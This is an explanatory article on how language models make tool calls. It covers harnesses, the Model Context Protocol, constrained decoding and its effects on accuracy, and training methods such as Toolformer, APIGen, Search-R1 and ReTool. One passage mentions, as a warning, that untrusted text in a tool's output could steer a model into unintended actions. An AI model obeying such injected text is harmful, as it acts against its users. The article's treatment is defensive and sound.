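# Tool calls by language models: how they work, how reliable they are, and what they show about planning and agency

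## What is a tool call, and who does what?

A tool call is a structured message in which a language model names a piece of software and supplies the inputs for running it. The software might be a search engine, a calculator, a customer database or a payment system. Chatbots use tool calls to look up today's news, coding assistants use them to edit files, and customer-service systems use them to issue refunds.

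A language model takes in a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words, punctuation marks) and produces a probability for every token that could come next. Software picks one, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again. Nothing in that process can open a web page or change a database record. When a model "searches the web", it produces text in an agreed format, and another program treats that text as a request and carries it out. *How tool use works*, a page of Anthropic's developer documentation, says that the model "never runs anything on its own".

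Engineers call that other program the harness, though some papers use the term "scaffold". The harness gives the model a list of available tools, finds the calls in the model's output, runs them and returns the results. A tool is any software that the model can call through the harness.

### One request for the weather

Suppose someone types "What's the weather in Paris?" into a chat application. This example comes from OpenAI's developer documentation, with small changes.

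Before the model produces anything, the harness adds a machine-readable description of each tool, called a schema, to the user's question. The schema lists the tool's name, its arguments and the values each argument may take. Developers usually write it in JSON (JavaScript Object Notation), a plain-text format that stores data as named fields inside braces and that almost any programming language can read.

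```json
{
  "name": "get_weather",
  "description": "Current weather for one place",
  "parameters": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "location": {"type": "string", "description": "City and country"},
      "units": {"type": "string", "enum": ["celsius", "fahrenheit"]}
    },
    "required": ["location", "units"]
  }
}
```

The `enum` field limits `units` to two values, and the `required` field makes both arguments mandatory. The schema doesn't describe how the tool works. The code behind `get_weather` could query a meteorological service or return a made-up number, and the model's input would be the same. Schemas also take up space in that input, which developers pay for. OpenAI suggests offering fewer than 20 tools at the start of a turn, partly to improve accuracy.

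The model now produces its output. It may answer in ordinary text, with no call at all. If it does request the tool, the output contains something like this:

```json
{
  "name": "get_weather",
  "arguments": {"location": "Paris, France", "units": "celsius"}
}
```

The user mentioned neither France nor Celsius. Hugging Face's *Tool use*, a guide to a widely used open-source library for running models, shows a small open model handling an almost identical question. The model fills in the country from the city's name and the unit from a standing instruction to use the local one. So a call contains some interpretation, which can be wrong even when the call is correctly formed. A user in Paris, Texas, for example, would get the weather for Paris, France.

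At this point the call is only a string of characters, and nothing has happened outside the model. The harness parses the string into a name and a set of arguments, then finds the function of that name in the developer's code and runs it. The function returns a result, perhaps `{"temperature": "25", "unit": "C"}`, and the harness adds this to the conversation with an identifier that links it to the call.

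The model then runs again on a longer text that includes the schemas, the question, the call and the result. It may write the final answer, that it is 25°C in Paris today, or it may write another call, in which case the harness repeats the process. *Tool Use and Function Calling*, a chapter of Lambert's textbook on training language models, gives the whole loop in about ten lines of code. The program runs the model, and if the response contains no tool calls, it returns the text and stops. Otherwise it runs each call, appends the results and runs the model again.

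In engineering, a model that runs in such a loop with tools is called an AI agent. Definitions vary, and many mention goals or autonomy, but in practice a model run by ten lines of code can be called an agent. Being an agent in this sense doesn't establish whether a system has agency, the philosophers' term for the capacity to act on goals or reasons of one's own.

The harness can run somewhere other than the developer's computer. For web search and some other tools, Anthropic runs the loop on its own servers, so the developer's application sends one request and receives a finished answer. The model still writes the search request, and other software carries it out.

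### From text commands to a common standard

Researchers arrived at this arrangement over about two years. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained OpenAI's GPT-3 to research questions by writing commands such as "Search" and "Quote" to a text-only browser, which ignored any other text. In *MRKL Systems*, Karpas, Abend and colleagues (2022) described a specialised neural network that routed each input to a calculator, a database or a general language model. In *ReAct*, Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) did no training for their main experiments. They put a few worked examples in the prompt that alternated written reasoning with actions such as a Wikipedia search, and the model continued the pattern. In *Toolformer*, Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023) placed calls in the middle of prose. When their model wrote an arrow after a call, software paused the generation, ran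 the tool, inserted the result and let the generation resume. A sentence about 400 out of 1,400 participants could thus take its "29%" from a calculator. In *Function calling and other API updates* (2023), OpenAI announced a commercial version in which developers described their functions in JSON and the model returned a JSON object of arguments. The programmer Simon Willison, in a blog note from the same day titled *OpenAI*, judged this to be in effect the ReAct pattern. Toolformer's experiments had allowed at most one call per input, but today a model can write several calls in a single response and can go on searching and reading until it produces an answer or reaches a limit on the number of rounds.

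As tools multiplied, developers needed a separate connection between each application and each tool. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard for offering tools to models, and it lets one connection serve many applications. Anthropic released it as open source in November 2024 (McCaffrey, 2026, *MCP Graduates to Enterprise Infrastructure*). In July 2026, the MCP project reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main software kits, in an announcement that included endorsements from Google Cloud, Microsoft and Amazon's AWS (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

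The architecture overview of the Model Context Protocol (2026) distinguishes a host, a client and a server. The host is the AI application and acts as the harness. The server is a program that offers tools. The host creates one client for each server to maintain the connection. A `tools/list` request fetches the tools' schemas, and a `tools/call` request sends a tool's name and arguments. The protocol therefore standardises the link between harness and tool, but not how the application uses the model.

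The current version of the protocol does not keep session state between requests, so the model has to pass some information from one call to the next. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the part of the specification on tool calls, gives the example of a shopping basket. The server creates the basket, stores its contents and returns an identifier such as `bsk_a1b2c3`, which the model must copy correctly into each later call to keep using the same basket. The specification also recommends, but does not require, that a person always be able to refuse a call.

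### Three events that look like one

"The AI checked the weather" describes three events: the model requested a tool, the tool ran successfully, and the model used the result correctly. A system can succeed at one of these and fail at the next.

A requested tool call can fail, and the Model Context Protocol (MCP) distinguishes two kinds of error. If the call names a tool that does not exist, or the message is malformed, the server returns a protocol error. If the tool exists but cannot do what the call requests, for instance because a departure date is in the past, the server returns an execution error. MCP advises applications to return execution errors to the model, which can often correct the arguments and try again. It describes recovery from protocol errors as less likely.

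A successful run means only that the code finished without reporting an error. For example, the demonstration weather tool in Hugging Face's guide doesn't look up the weather. It returns 22 for any city on any day, as noted in a comment in the code. The model writes a sensible call, the function runs, and the model reports that the temperature in Paris right now is 22°C, which would be correct only by luck.

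The arithmetic experiments of Karpas and colleagues show the opposite case, in which the tool works correctly but the request is wrong. Their language model only extracted the numbers and the operation from a question, and a calculator computed the answer, so every wrong answer came from a wrong request. After training on questions written in digits, the system correctly answered all the test questions in digits but only 15.6% of those in words, such as "twenty seven plus thirteen".

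The last event is the model's use of the result. Yao and colleagues had Google's PaLM model answer questions that required facts from several Wikipedia pages, then read 50 of its failed attempts. In 23% of them, the search had returned nothing useful. In 47%, the reasoning had gone wrong, which includes cases where the model kept repeating the same steps. In most of the others, the answer was right but did not match the wording of the official one. PaLM is a 2022 model, so the percentages are dated, but the method is still useful. Someone had to read the whole record of each attempt to find out which event had failed.

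Using a result correctly can also mean not acting on it. When OpenAI launched its interface for tool calls in 2023, it warned that untrusted text in a tool's output could steer a model into unintended actions. It advised developers to have the user confirm any action with real-world effects, such as sending an email or making a purchase.

### A ladder of claims

People cite tool use in support of claims that differ greatly in strength. Take a system that receives an instruction to cancel a customer's flight and book a later one. Six things might be true of it:

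1. The call is well formed. It parses, it names a tool that exists and its arguments fit the schema.
2. It is the right call. The tool and the arguments suit what the customer wants at this point.
3. The task gets done. At the end the old booking is gone, and the customer has a seat on the later flight.
4. It gets done every time, for this customer and for the next hundred with the same request.
5. The system planned it. It chose the early calls by representing and comparing what later ones would lead to.
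6. The system is an agent. It acted on goals or reasons of its own.

Success at one level of tool use is not evidence of success at the next. A harness can ensure that a call fits the schema by blocking every token that would break it, but the model can still cancel the wrong flight. Or it may cancel the right flight and then make the wrong booking call, leaving the customer without a seat. One success is also weak evidence of reliability. If a system succeeds nine times in ten and its attempts are independent, it is more likely than not to fail at least once in eight attempts.

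The upper rungs need different evidence, because we cannot tell from outcomes alone how a system produced them. A fixed script could cancel and rebook flights without error and without comparing possible futures. A route-finding program does compare possible futures, but whether it has goals of its own remains an open question even when everyone agrees on how it works.

The later history of ReAct shows how easily a reader can skip a rung. On ALFWorld, a text-based game of household tasks, Yao and colleagues achieved a success rate 34 percentage points higher than that of systems trained by imitation and reinforcement learning, with only one or two worked examples in the prompt. They credited the written reasoning between the actions, which they said helped the model form and update plans. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) reports experiments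 that varied the reasoning and the examples separately. Performance depended on how closely the worked examples resembled the task, not on interleaving reasoning with action or on the content of the reasoning. Changes as slight as swapping in synonyms could upset the results. The success rate is still evidence for the third rung, since the tasks did get done, but it was never evidence for the fifth.

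## How does a model produce a well-formed call?

A model may write a well-formed call unaided because its training included many calls in the same format. Alternatively, the decoder, the software that picks each token from the model's probabilities, may block every token that would break the format. The finished call looks the same either way, so we have to examine how each token was picked to know which happened.

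### One sequence of tokens

A language model receives messages, tool schemas and tool results as a single sequence of tokens. Open models therefore come with a chat template, a fixed text layout for combining them. Markers in the layout show where each message begins and ends, and whether it comes from the user, the model or a tool.

Hugging Face's library lets a developer supply an ordinary Python function as a tool. The library builds a schema from the function's name, its arguments and their types, and the comment that documents them. The template writes the schema and the conversation into the prompt, then adds a marker that opens the model's turn. The model continues the text from there. OpenAI does something similar on its own servers. According to its developer guide, *Function calling*, the functions go into the system message (the standing instructions at the head of a conversation)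 "in a syntax the model has been trained on".

Tool calls may fail or come out inconsistently if the template doesn't match the model's training, according to the documentation of SGLang, an open-source program for running models on servers. For example, some of Meta's Llama models can write calls as Python code. Without the matching template, a developer has to spell out that format in the prompt, and a model trained heavily on JSON may still write JSON.

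The model starts a call by producing a marker. In Alibaba's Qwen models, the marker is a tag reading "tool_call", which is a single token in the vocabulary, so whether the model calls a tool or answers in prose can depend on the probability of one token. The small open model in Hugging Face's guide uses the same tag. It writes the opening tag, a JSON object, a closing tag and a token that ends the message.

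The harness uses a parser to find the call's opening tag and decode the text up to the closing one. The template then turns the call and its result back into text for the next round. OpenAI's interface stores the arguments as a JSON string, while Hugging Face's library takes them as a decoded object, so a developer who passes the string to the template may get errors or strange behaviour from the model.

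Each model family has its own conventions for tool calls, and SGLang lists 18 parsers. Qwen's coding models need a different parser from the rest of the Qwen series. The parser for the MiniCPM5 family also repairs some mistakes. If the model omits an argument's closing tag, the parser adds it. Whether a call counts as well formed therefore depends partly on which mistakes the parser can repair.

### JSON, Python and plain text

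Here is the weather request from the previous section in JSON, and then in the Python style that some Llama models use:

```
{"name": "get_weather",
 "arguments": {"location": "Paris, France", "units": "celsius"}}

[get_weather(location="Paris, France", units="celsius")]
```

Both versions contain the same information. The square brackets make the Python version a list, so the model can add a second call after a comma. Other model families, such as IBM's Granite 4.2, put the function and each argument between opening and closing tags, like those in HTML.

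JSON is awkward when an argument is a long text. To send a 50-line program as a JSON string, the model has to write a backslash code for every line break and every quotation mark, and one slip can make the whole call unreadable. OpenAI also offers "custom tools", which accept any text as input, so the model can write the program without these codes. A developer can restrict the text by attaching a grammar, a set of rules that defines which strings are allowed. One of OpenAI's example grammars accepts only timestamps such as "August 7th 2025 at 10AM".

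### Blocking the illegal tokens

Constrained decoding means blocking, at each step of generation, every token that would break a given grammar or schema. It works like this:

1. Before generation starts, software compiles the tool's schema into a grammar.
2. The model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, as usual.
3. The software works out which tokens could legally come next, given the grammar and the text so far.
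4. It sets the probability of all other tokens to zero. Engineers call this masking.
5. It divides the remaining probabilities by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again, and picks a token from them.

Steps 2 to 5 repeat until the call is complete. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, write the masking and the division as one formula. If p(t) is the model's probability for token t, and Z is the total probability of all legal tokens, then the new probability is

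p′(t) = p(t) / Z if t is legal, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the model has written the weather call up to the value of `units`, where the schema allows only "celsius" and "fahrenheit". For simplicity, suppose also that each unit is one token.

| Next token | Model's probability | Legal? | After masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| kelvin | 0.5 | no | 0 |
| celsius | 0.3 | yes | 0.75 |
| fahrenheit | 0.1 | yes | 0.25 |
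| all others | 0.1 | no | 0 |

Here Z is 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4, so "celsius" rises to 0.3 / 0.4 = 0.75 and "fahrenheit" to 0.25. The call will be valid whichever one the software picks, even though the model had given "kelvin" the highest probability. If the user had asked for kelvin, the call would be valid but wrong, and a reader couldn't tell from its text that the mask had removed the right answer.

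The set of legal tokens changes as the model writes. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) gives the example of an object with one field called "value". An opening brace is legal at the start, but not once the output reads `{"val`. OpenAI compiles schemas into context-free grammars, which can describe structures nested inside themselves to any depth. Some other systems use finite-state machines, which have a fixed number of states and so cannot, in general, count how many brackets are still open.

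All this takes some time. In 2024, OpenAI needed up to ten seconds to process a typical new schema and up to a minute for a complex one, then reused the result. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, found that a JSON constraint slowed generation in two open models by a factor of 1.05 to 1.27. Verma had predicted a factor of at least 2.

A subtler problem is that the mask works one token at a time, which *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) calls myopic. Suppose a model is equally likely to start with either of two tool names. Without the mask, it would write legal arguments 90% of the time after the first name and 1% of the time after the second, so the second tool would appear in about one in 91 of its legal calls. With the mask, the second tool appears in half of all calls, because both names are legal when the software picks one, and the mask then forces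 the arguments to be legal too. Existing methods correct for this only approximately, because the exact calculation is intractable.

### What strict mode guarantees

OpenAI released constrained decoding for tool calls in August 2024. On its own test of complicated schemas, its new model GPT-4o matched the schema 93% of the time from training alone and 100% of the time with the constraint. GPT-4 from June 2023 scored below 40%. People often quote that score alongside the 100%, but the two results come from different models as well as different decoders.

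Developers now switch the feature on by setting `strict` to true in a tool's definition, and OpenAI recommends always doing so. The schema must then list every argument as required and forbid any argument it doesn't mention. A developer can still make an argument optional in effect by allowing the value `null`. OpenAI's software would reject a strict request that used the weather schema in the previous section, because that schema lacks the line that forbids extra arguments.

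If the developer leaves the setting out, the guarantee depends on the interface, even with the same model and tools. OpenAI's newer interface, Responses, tries to convert the schema to a form that strict mode accepts. If it can't, it falls back to best effort and marks the tool as not strict in its reply. The older one, Chat Completions, doesn't enforce the schema unless the developer turns on strict mode.

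When its conditions are met, the guarantee covers more than names and types. OpenAI's guide to structured outputs lists number ranges, text patterns, and formats such as dates and email addresses among the rules a schema can enforce. It also lists exceptions. The model may refuse a request for safety reasons, and the refusal need not follow the schema. The output may hit a length limit before the call is complete. If a customer's fine-tuned model makes several calls in a single turn, strict mode is off for those calls.

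A tool call that is cut off can still look complete. According to SGLang, a call that hits the length limit may still parse and pass the schema check with part of an argument missing. The same can happen with a stop sequence, a piece of text that ends generation wherever it occurs. If the sequence appears inside an argument, SGLang reports that the call ended normally. An email tool that receives such a call could send only half the message.

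The guarantee also covers only the form of a call. OpenAI notes that a model will always try to fit the schema, and may invent values if the user's input is unrelated to it. According to OpenAI's help page, the guarantee applies "when the model emits a function call", but developers can also force the model to make one. In SGLang, the `tool_choice` setting uses a grammar to make the model call at least one tool, or a particular tool.

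### Does the constraint make answers worse?

Researchers have disagreed since 2024 about whether format restrictions make models' answers worse. *Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tested models under three arrangements. The strictest was an enforced JSON mode. The second asked for a format in the prompt but didn't enforce it. The loosest let the model answer in ordinary language, and a second step converted the answer. Models reasoned worse under format restrictions, and stricter ones generally did more harm, while converting the answer afterwards did almost none. JSON mode could help with classification, however. On a medical diagnosis dataset, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash did much better in that mode, perhaps because it narrowed the range of possible answers.

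Kurt objected in *Say What You Mean*, a post on the blog of .txt, which develops structured-generation software. According to Nguyen and colleagues' summary, he argued that the constrained and unconstrained settings were not comparable. He has a commercial interest in the answer, but Yuan, Zhao and colleagues raise a similar doubt in *Quantifying the Impact of Structured Output Format on Large Language Models*, where they name weakly controlled comparisons as a possible flaw in earlier work.

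Lee and colleagues ran a cleaner test that kept the prompt fixed and switched only the mask on and off. They tested six open models on competition mathematics, graduate-level science questions and logic puzzles. Asking for a format lowered accuracy by 3.9 percentage points on average, and enforcing it lowered accuracy by another 1.6. The loss was statistically significant in 39 combinations of model, task and format, and in 36 of these the request alone was enough to cause it. Accuracy probably fell because the models wrote out less reasoning. The structured answer was shorter than the free-form one in 71% of cases, and answers changed from right to wrong most often where the length had changed the most.

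Nguyen and colleagues go further and prove that, under certain conditions, masking never lowers the probability of the correct answer. Let p be the probability that the model assigns to the complete correct answer without the mask, and let Z₁, Z₂ and so on be the total probability of the legal tokens at each step. With the mask, the probability of the correct answer becomes p / (Z₁ × Z₂ × …). No Z is greater than 1, so the result is never smaller than p. In the weather example, if "celsius" is right, masking raises its probability from 0.3 to 0.75.

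The proof is sound, but it depends heavily on its conditions. The correct answer has to be legal. If it is "kelvin", which the mask forbids, the mask reduces its probability from 0.5 to 0. The prompt and any reasoning before the answer also have to be the same with and without the mask, so the proof doesn't cover a model that must do its reasoning inside the JSON object, under the mask.

Verma's measurements seem to contradict Lee and colleagues outright. On 200 grade-school mathematics problems, asking for JSON did little harm and sometimes helped, while enforcing it cost between 1.2 and 25.3 percentage points. The figures are percentages of correct answers:

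| Model | Free text | JSON requested | JSON enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 90.9 | 95.1 | 93.9 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 73.8 | 79.5 | 75.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.9 | 80.5 | 55.2 |

Verma describes the enforced result for gpt-oss-20b as noisy. Verma also reports that Qwen3-8B scored only 27.2% in free text in the first run, far below its usual level, because a setting had left its long reasoning mode on. Most answers hit the length limit before they reached a number. This error alone produced what looked like a 27-point format effect.

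Three of these studies tested Qwen3-8B, and their results show how much the set-up matters. Verma found that enforcement lowered the model's score by 1.2 points. Lee and colleagues used harder mathematics and found that enforcing JSON as well as requesting it lowered the score by a further 6.5 points. Nguyen and colleagues used the same grade-school benchmark as Verma, but their constraint also required the answer to be a non-negative whole number, and the score rose from 56.7% to 90.9%.

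Most of that jump comes from the scoring. Nguyen and colleagues count an answer as wrong if it doesn't parse in the required format, and only 62.6% of Qwen3-8B's outputs parsed without the constraint. Some models reasoned in ordinary text before giving the JSON, and others wrapped the JSON in the marks programmers use to set off code. Google's Gemma2-9B scored 0% without the constraint and 86.7% with it. Even without it, the model could do the arithmetic, since it scored 82.9% when the format let it reason in prose first. Lee and colleagues accepted correct answers from badly formatted outputs, so repairing the format could not raise a model's score, and only the constraint's harmful effects showed.

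Ray (2026), in *The Constraint Tax*, reports both kinds of score for the same outputs. Three models with under two billion parameters each attempted a thousand simple problems in several formats. Enforcing a schema raised the share of valid outputs from 61.5% to 100%, but lowered the share with the right answer from 19.7% to 11.0%. The share that was both right and usable by software fell from 12.0% to 11.0%. This stricter count is the better guide for tool calls, since a harness can't run a call that it can't parse. Without the schema, many failures were visible as broken JSON, whereas with it nearly all of them were valid objects with the wrong content.

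Ray's other experiment is harder to explain away. Qwen2.5-1.5B wrote calls to create calendar events in 200 examples. Every output was valid both when the prompt merely asked for JSON and when the decoder enforced the schema, but the share that were right fell from 91.5% to 48.0% with enforcement. Nearly all the errors were in the meeting-length field. For example, a request for 30 minutes with Leo became a booking for 180 minutes.

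Neither parsing nor masking in itself can explain this. A mask has no effect unless the model would otherwise pick an illegal token, so if the free outputs had all been legal under the grammar, the constrained run should have scored about the same. Either the grammar blocked some outputs that the validity check accepts, or the two runs differed in some other way. One possible cause is the order of the fields. A check on finished JSON accepts any order, but a decoder may impose one, and OpenAI's always follows the schema. Ray's prompt mentions the length of the meeting first, while the schema puts it fourth, after the title, date and start time. This explanation is a guess, since Ray didn't isolate the cause. Ray did find that the accuracy of one model, SmolLM2, depended on which program ran the constrained decoding, which also suggests that software details matter.

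The effect of constraint also depends on the type of model. In *The Hidden Cost of Structure*, Schall and de Melo compared 11 models and found that base models, which have had no training to follow instructions, often gained from constraint, while instruction-tuned models frequently lost accuracy on generation tasks. SmolLM2 also gained in Ray's main experiment, because its unconstrained JSON was so poor. Lee and colleagues found that asking for a format caused little or no loss in three recent closed models. But one of them, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 nano, lost 59 points on competition mathematics when the decoder enforced XML. It filled the answer field with phrases such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints". It had no such trouble with JSON, and Lee and colleagues suspect that its training had covered few other formats.

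On the whole, the evidence suggests that a mask does little harm when the right answer is legal and the model has already finished reasoning. The harm comes mostly from making a model reason and format at the same time. Researchers on both sides of the dispute recommend much the same remedy, which is to let the model reason freely and constrain only the final output. When Lee and colleagues had models answer in prose and then reformat the answer, accuracy was on average 6.8 points higher than when the models did both at once. Hidden reasoning before the visible answer also removed most of the loss on their reasoning tasks.

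Most of this research concerns answers to problems rather than tool calls, and Lee and colleagues warn against applying their results to function calling, where the schema is part of what makes a call correct. Verma tested function calls directly, on a public benchmark. For Qwen3-8B, enforcing the schema raised the share of valid calls from 84.5% to 100%, but the share that matched the expected function and arguments rose only from 52.0% to 57.5%.

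### What a valid call is evidence of

When a grammar enforces validity, a score of 100% is no evidence that the model understands the tool, the request or even the format, because the decoder is what makes the calls valid. If a program that gave every token in the vocabulary the same probability replaced the model, every call that reached its closing brace would still be valid. Under the weather schema, with the mask on, `units` would always be "celsius" or "fahrenheit". The `location` would be gibberish, but it would be a string, as the schema requires.

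GPT-4o matched 93% of OpenAI's test schemas from training alone, without enforcement, which shows that it had learned to follow complicated formats. But a call can follow the format and still be the wrong call. In Verma's test, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B wrote valid calls every time without constraints, but only a little over half of those calls were the right ones.

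## How do models learn to call tools?

Models learn which tool to request, and when, through training; a mask can only make the call valid. Much of this learning builds on pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token of a huge body of text. *How LLMs are trained for function calling*, a blog essay, points out that this text contains a lot of code and JSON, so the model has already been trained on function definitions and calls before anyone offers it a tool. The essay also notes that companies disclose little about the training that follows. OpenAI said in 2023 that it had fine-tuned its models to detect when to call a function, but didn't say how. Most public knowledge of the methods therefore comes from research on open models.

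### Toolformer's filter

In 2023, Schick and colleagues had a model label its own training text with calls. They started from GPT-J, an open model with 6.7 billion parameters, a collection of ordinary web pages and five tools, including a calculator, a calendar and a Wikipedia search. People wrote only a handful of example calls for each tool. The rest was automatic:

1. GPT-J reads a passage after a prompt that contains the examples. Software computes, for each position, the probability that the model would start a call there, and keeps the likeliest positions.
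2. GPT-J writes several candidate calls at each of those positions.
3. Software runs every call.
4. A filter keeps a call only if its result makes the following text easier to predict.

Schick and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-J on the same passages with the surviving calls and their results inserted.

The filter works with a loss, which for one token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. The loss is zero if the model was certain of the token and grows as the probability falls. The filter adds up the losses of the next five tokens, with weights of 1/3, 4/15, 1/5, 2/15 and 1/15, so the tokens nearest the call count most. It keeps the call if

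L⁻ − L⁺ ≥ τ

Here L⁺ is the weighted loss when the model's input includes the call and its result. L⁻ is the lower of the loss with no call and the loss with the call but no result. The threshold τ sets how much the result must reduce the loss. Without the comparison to a call without a result, a call could pass just because its wording revealed the answer.

Suppose that, in the earlier sentence about 400 out of 1,400 participants, GPT-J gives the "29" in "29%" a probability of 0.05 with no call, 0.04 with a calculator call but no result, and 0.9 with both the call and its result. Suppose also that the next four tokens are equally likely in all three cases. The losses on those four tokens cancel, which leaves 1/3 × (ln 0.9 − ln 0.05) ≈ 0.96. The call would pass a threshold of 0.5 and narrowly fail a threshold of 1.

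The filter tests whether a call improves prediction, which is an imperfect guide to whether the call is useful. In one example from Schick and colleagues, GPT-J divided 85 by 23 in a sentence beginning "85 patients (23%)". The call scored −0.02, so the filter rightly dropped it. But a Wikipedia search for "Fast train success", prompted by an advertising slogan, scored 0.92 even though it returned notes on a 1971 single. A sensible calendar call before the words "Easter Egg Hunt" scored only 0.33. The method was also wasteful, since more than a million documents yielded only a few thousand useful calculator calls.

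The trained model solved 40.4% of one set of arithmetic word problems with its tools, against 14.8% with calls disabled. That result relied on a change to the decoder, which started a call whenever the opening marker was among the ten most likely next tokens. On a set of general-knowledge questions, the model called a tool for 8.5% of questions under ordinary decoding and for all of them with the change. Training had made calls more likely, but they were rarely the most likely continuation. Because GPT-J had generated the calls for each tool separately, the training data contained no examples of one tool's output being used as another's input.

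### Learning from example calls

Each supervised training example contains a request, some schemas and the correct call, and training raises the probability of each token in that call. According to Lambert, the early system Gorilla learned to use 1,645 APIs (interfaces through which one program uses another), and ToolLLM extended the approach to more than 16,000.

People are expensive, so language models now write most of the examples, requests and calls alike. Many of these examples are wrong. Liu, Hoang and colleagues (2024), in *APIGen*, put each one through three checks:

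- A format check parses the JSON and rejects any function or argument that the schemas don't contain.
- An execution check runs the call and rejects it if it fails or times out.
- A semantic check asks another language model whether the call and its result fit the request. This is meant to catch calls that run perfectly well but answer the wrong question.

A coding model with 33 billion parameters wrote 40,000 examples. The format check removed 4,311 of them, the execution check 15,496 and the semantic check 6,424, which left about a third. A stronger model's examples passed 84% of the time. Putting rejected examples back into the training data made the resulting models worse, especially the smaller of the two.

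Checking calls by executing them requires working tools. APIGen kept only 3,539 of ToolLLM's 16,464 APIs after removing those that were dead or badly documented or that took no arguments. *ToolACE* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) avoided this problem by simulating the calls instead of executing them. It assembled 26,507 APIs, some real and some invented, and used language models to play the user, the assistant and the tool. Fixed rules check that each call names a listed tool, supplies the required arguments and matches the documented formats. Other language models check that the argument values come from the conversation, that the replies serve the request and that the simulated results match the tool's definition. The method covers far more kinds of tool than APIGen, but it doesn't test whether the calls would work. Even so, a model with eight billion parameters trained on this data rivalled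 the GPT-4 models of the time on public tests of function calling.

A model trained by imitation learns to call tools when its examples usually do, which may not be when a user needs a call. *SFT or RL for Tool-Calling Agents?* (Laskar, Fu and TN, 2026) reports that APIGen's dataset contains no examples where the right response is to make no call. *Hammer* (Lin, Wen and colleagues, 2024) had already shown the effect of this gap. As small models trained on that dataset got better at choosing functions, they got worse at recognising when none fitted. To correct this, the researchers added 7,500 examples in which they had removed the right function and made an empty list the correct answer. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the best training mixture contained about 10% of these examples. A higher share made the model better at abstaining but worse at making calls.

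### Learning from results

Reinforcement learning can train a model to call tools without examples of correct calls. The model attempts a task, the harness runs its calls, and a program scores the outcome. Training then makes the behaviour in successful attempts more likely.

In *Search-R1*, Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained models this way to answer factual questions. They instructed the model to reason first and to put any search query between two tags. The harness ran each search and returned passages to the model, up to a fixed number of actions. The reward depended only on whether the final answer matched the reference answer. Across seven sets of questions, the trained model with seven billion parameters scored an average of 41% higher than methods that supply search results without such training, and the one with three billion scored 20% higher. These are relative gains, so a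 rise from 30% to 42% of questions answered correctly would count as 40%.

One of the algorithms they used is group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which has become common in this research. The model attempts the same task several times, and each attempt gets a score called an advantage:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose four attempts at a question earn rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the successful attempt has an advantage of about 1.73 and each failure has an advantage of about −0.58. Training raises the probability of every token the model wrote in the successful attempt and lowers the probability of those it wrote in the failures. A cap limits how much the model gains from changing any token's probability in one update, and most versions add a penalty for moving far from the original model.

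The record of an attempt also contains text that the model didn't write, such as the retrieved passages. If the loss included them, training would make the model more likely to reproduce the wording of a Wikipedia article after a successful search, and less likely to after an unsuccessful one. Jin and colleagues therefore compute the loss only over the tokens the model wrote. The passages still influence what the model writes next. According to Lambert, developers typically exclude tool outputs from the loss when training models to use tools.

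With GRPO, a model learns only from differences between attempts in the same group. If every attempt fails in the same way, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the task, as *Teacher-Guided Tool Learning for Small Language Models via Bidirectional KL Constraints* (2026) points out. The same happens if every attempt succeeds. Every token in an attempt also shares one advantage, so if only right answers are rewarded, a pointless search that precedes a right answer is reinforced as much as a useful one. *ToolVision* (2026), which concerns tools for examining images, describes a more selective reward. The model first attempts each question with and without tools, and training then gives extra reward for successful tool use only on questions where the tools had helped.

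### Calls in the middle of reasoning

Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. Reinforcement learning strengthened this behavior by rewarding correct answers. At first, the models did all their reasoning in text, including arithmetic. In 2025, several groups let models call tools while reasoning and still based the reward on the final answer.

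Feng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *ReTool*, trained a model to call a tool that runs Python code. They first had a language model replace the hand calculations in written solutions to mathematics problems with code and its output, and discarded any solution that no longer ended in the right answer. They trained the model on the remaining solutions, then used reinforcement learning on new problems. The harness ran each block of code as the model finished it, and returned error messages as well as results. The reward was 1 for a right final answer and −1 for a wrong one, whether or not the code ran. The training algorithm was PPO, which is related to GRPO but estimates the expected reward with a second trained network instead of the group average.

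The table gives the percentage of correct answers on two years of AIME, an American school mathematics competition, averaged over 32 runs. The starting model in every row is Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct.

| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7 | – |
| Examples with code | 40.9 | 34.5 |
| Text examples, then reinforcement learning without code | 40.0 | 36.7 |
| Examples with code, then reinforcement learning with code | 67.0 | 49.3 |

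Current models score far higher, but the comparison is still useful. Imitating code use and practising without code each brought the model to about 40% on the 2024 problems. Practising with code brought it to 67%, in fewer than half as many training steps as practising without code. By the end, the model used code on nearly 98% of the problems, and its answers had shrunk from about 10,000 tokens to 6,000, probably because code had replaced long calculations.

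Lambert describes OpenAI's o3 as a step change in this kind of multi-step tool use. It is less clear how much of the skill reinforcement learning creates. *ToolVision* argues that in practice it mainly sharpens behaviour that supervised training has already taught, and ReTool fits that description, since its starting examples were full of code. Search-R1 needed much less preparation, because an instruction in the prompt was enough to produce some searches that reinforcement learning could then reward.

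### Does reinforcement learning beat imitation?

Much of the research called reinforcement learning rewards the model for making the right call, rather than for finishing the task. *SpaceTools* (2025) describes a conventional set-up in which the tools never run during training and the model gets its reward for reproducing a reference call. Search-R1 and ReTool instead reward finishing the task.

Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2025), in *ToolRL*, used GRPO with a detailed call-matching reward. The model earns points for the right layout and for tool names, argument names and argument values that match the reference. Partial credit lets the algorithm learn even when no attempt is perfect. However, *MATCH* (2026) warns that simply adding up the points can reward arguments attached to the wrong tool, so it gives no credit for arguments until the tool's name is right.

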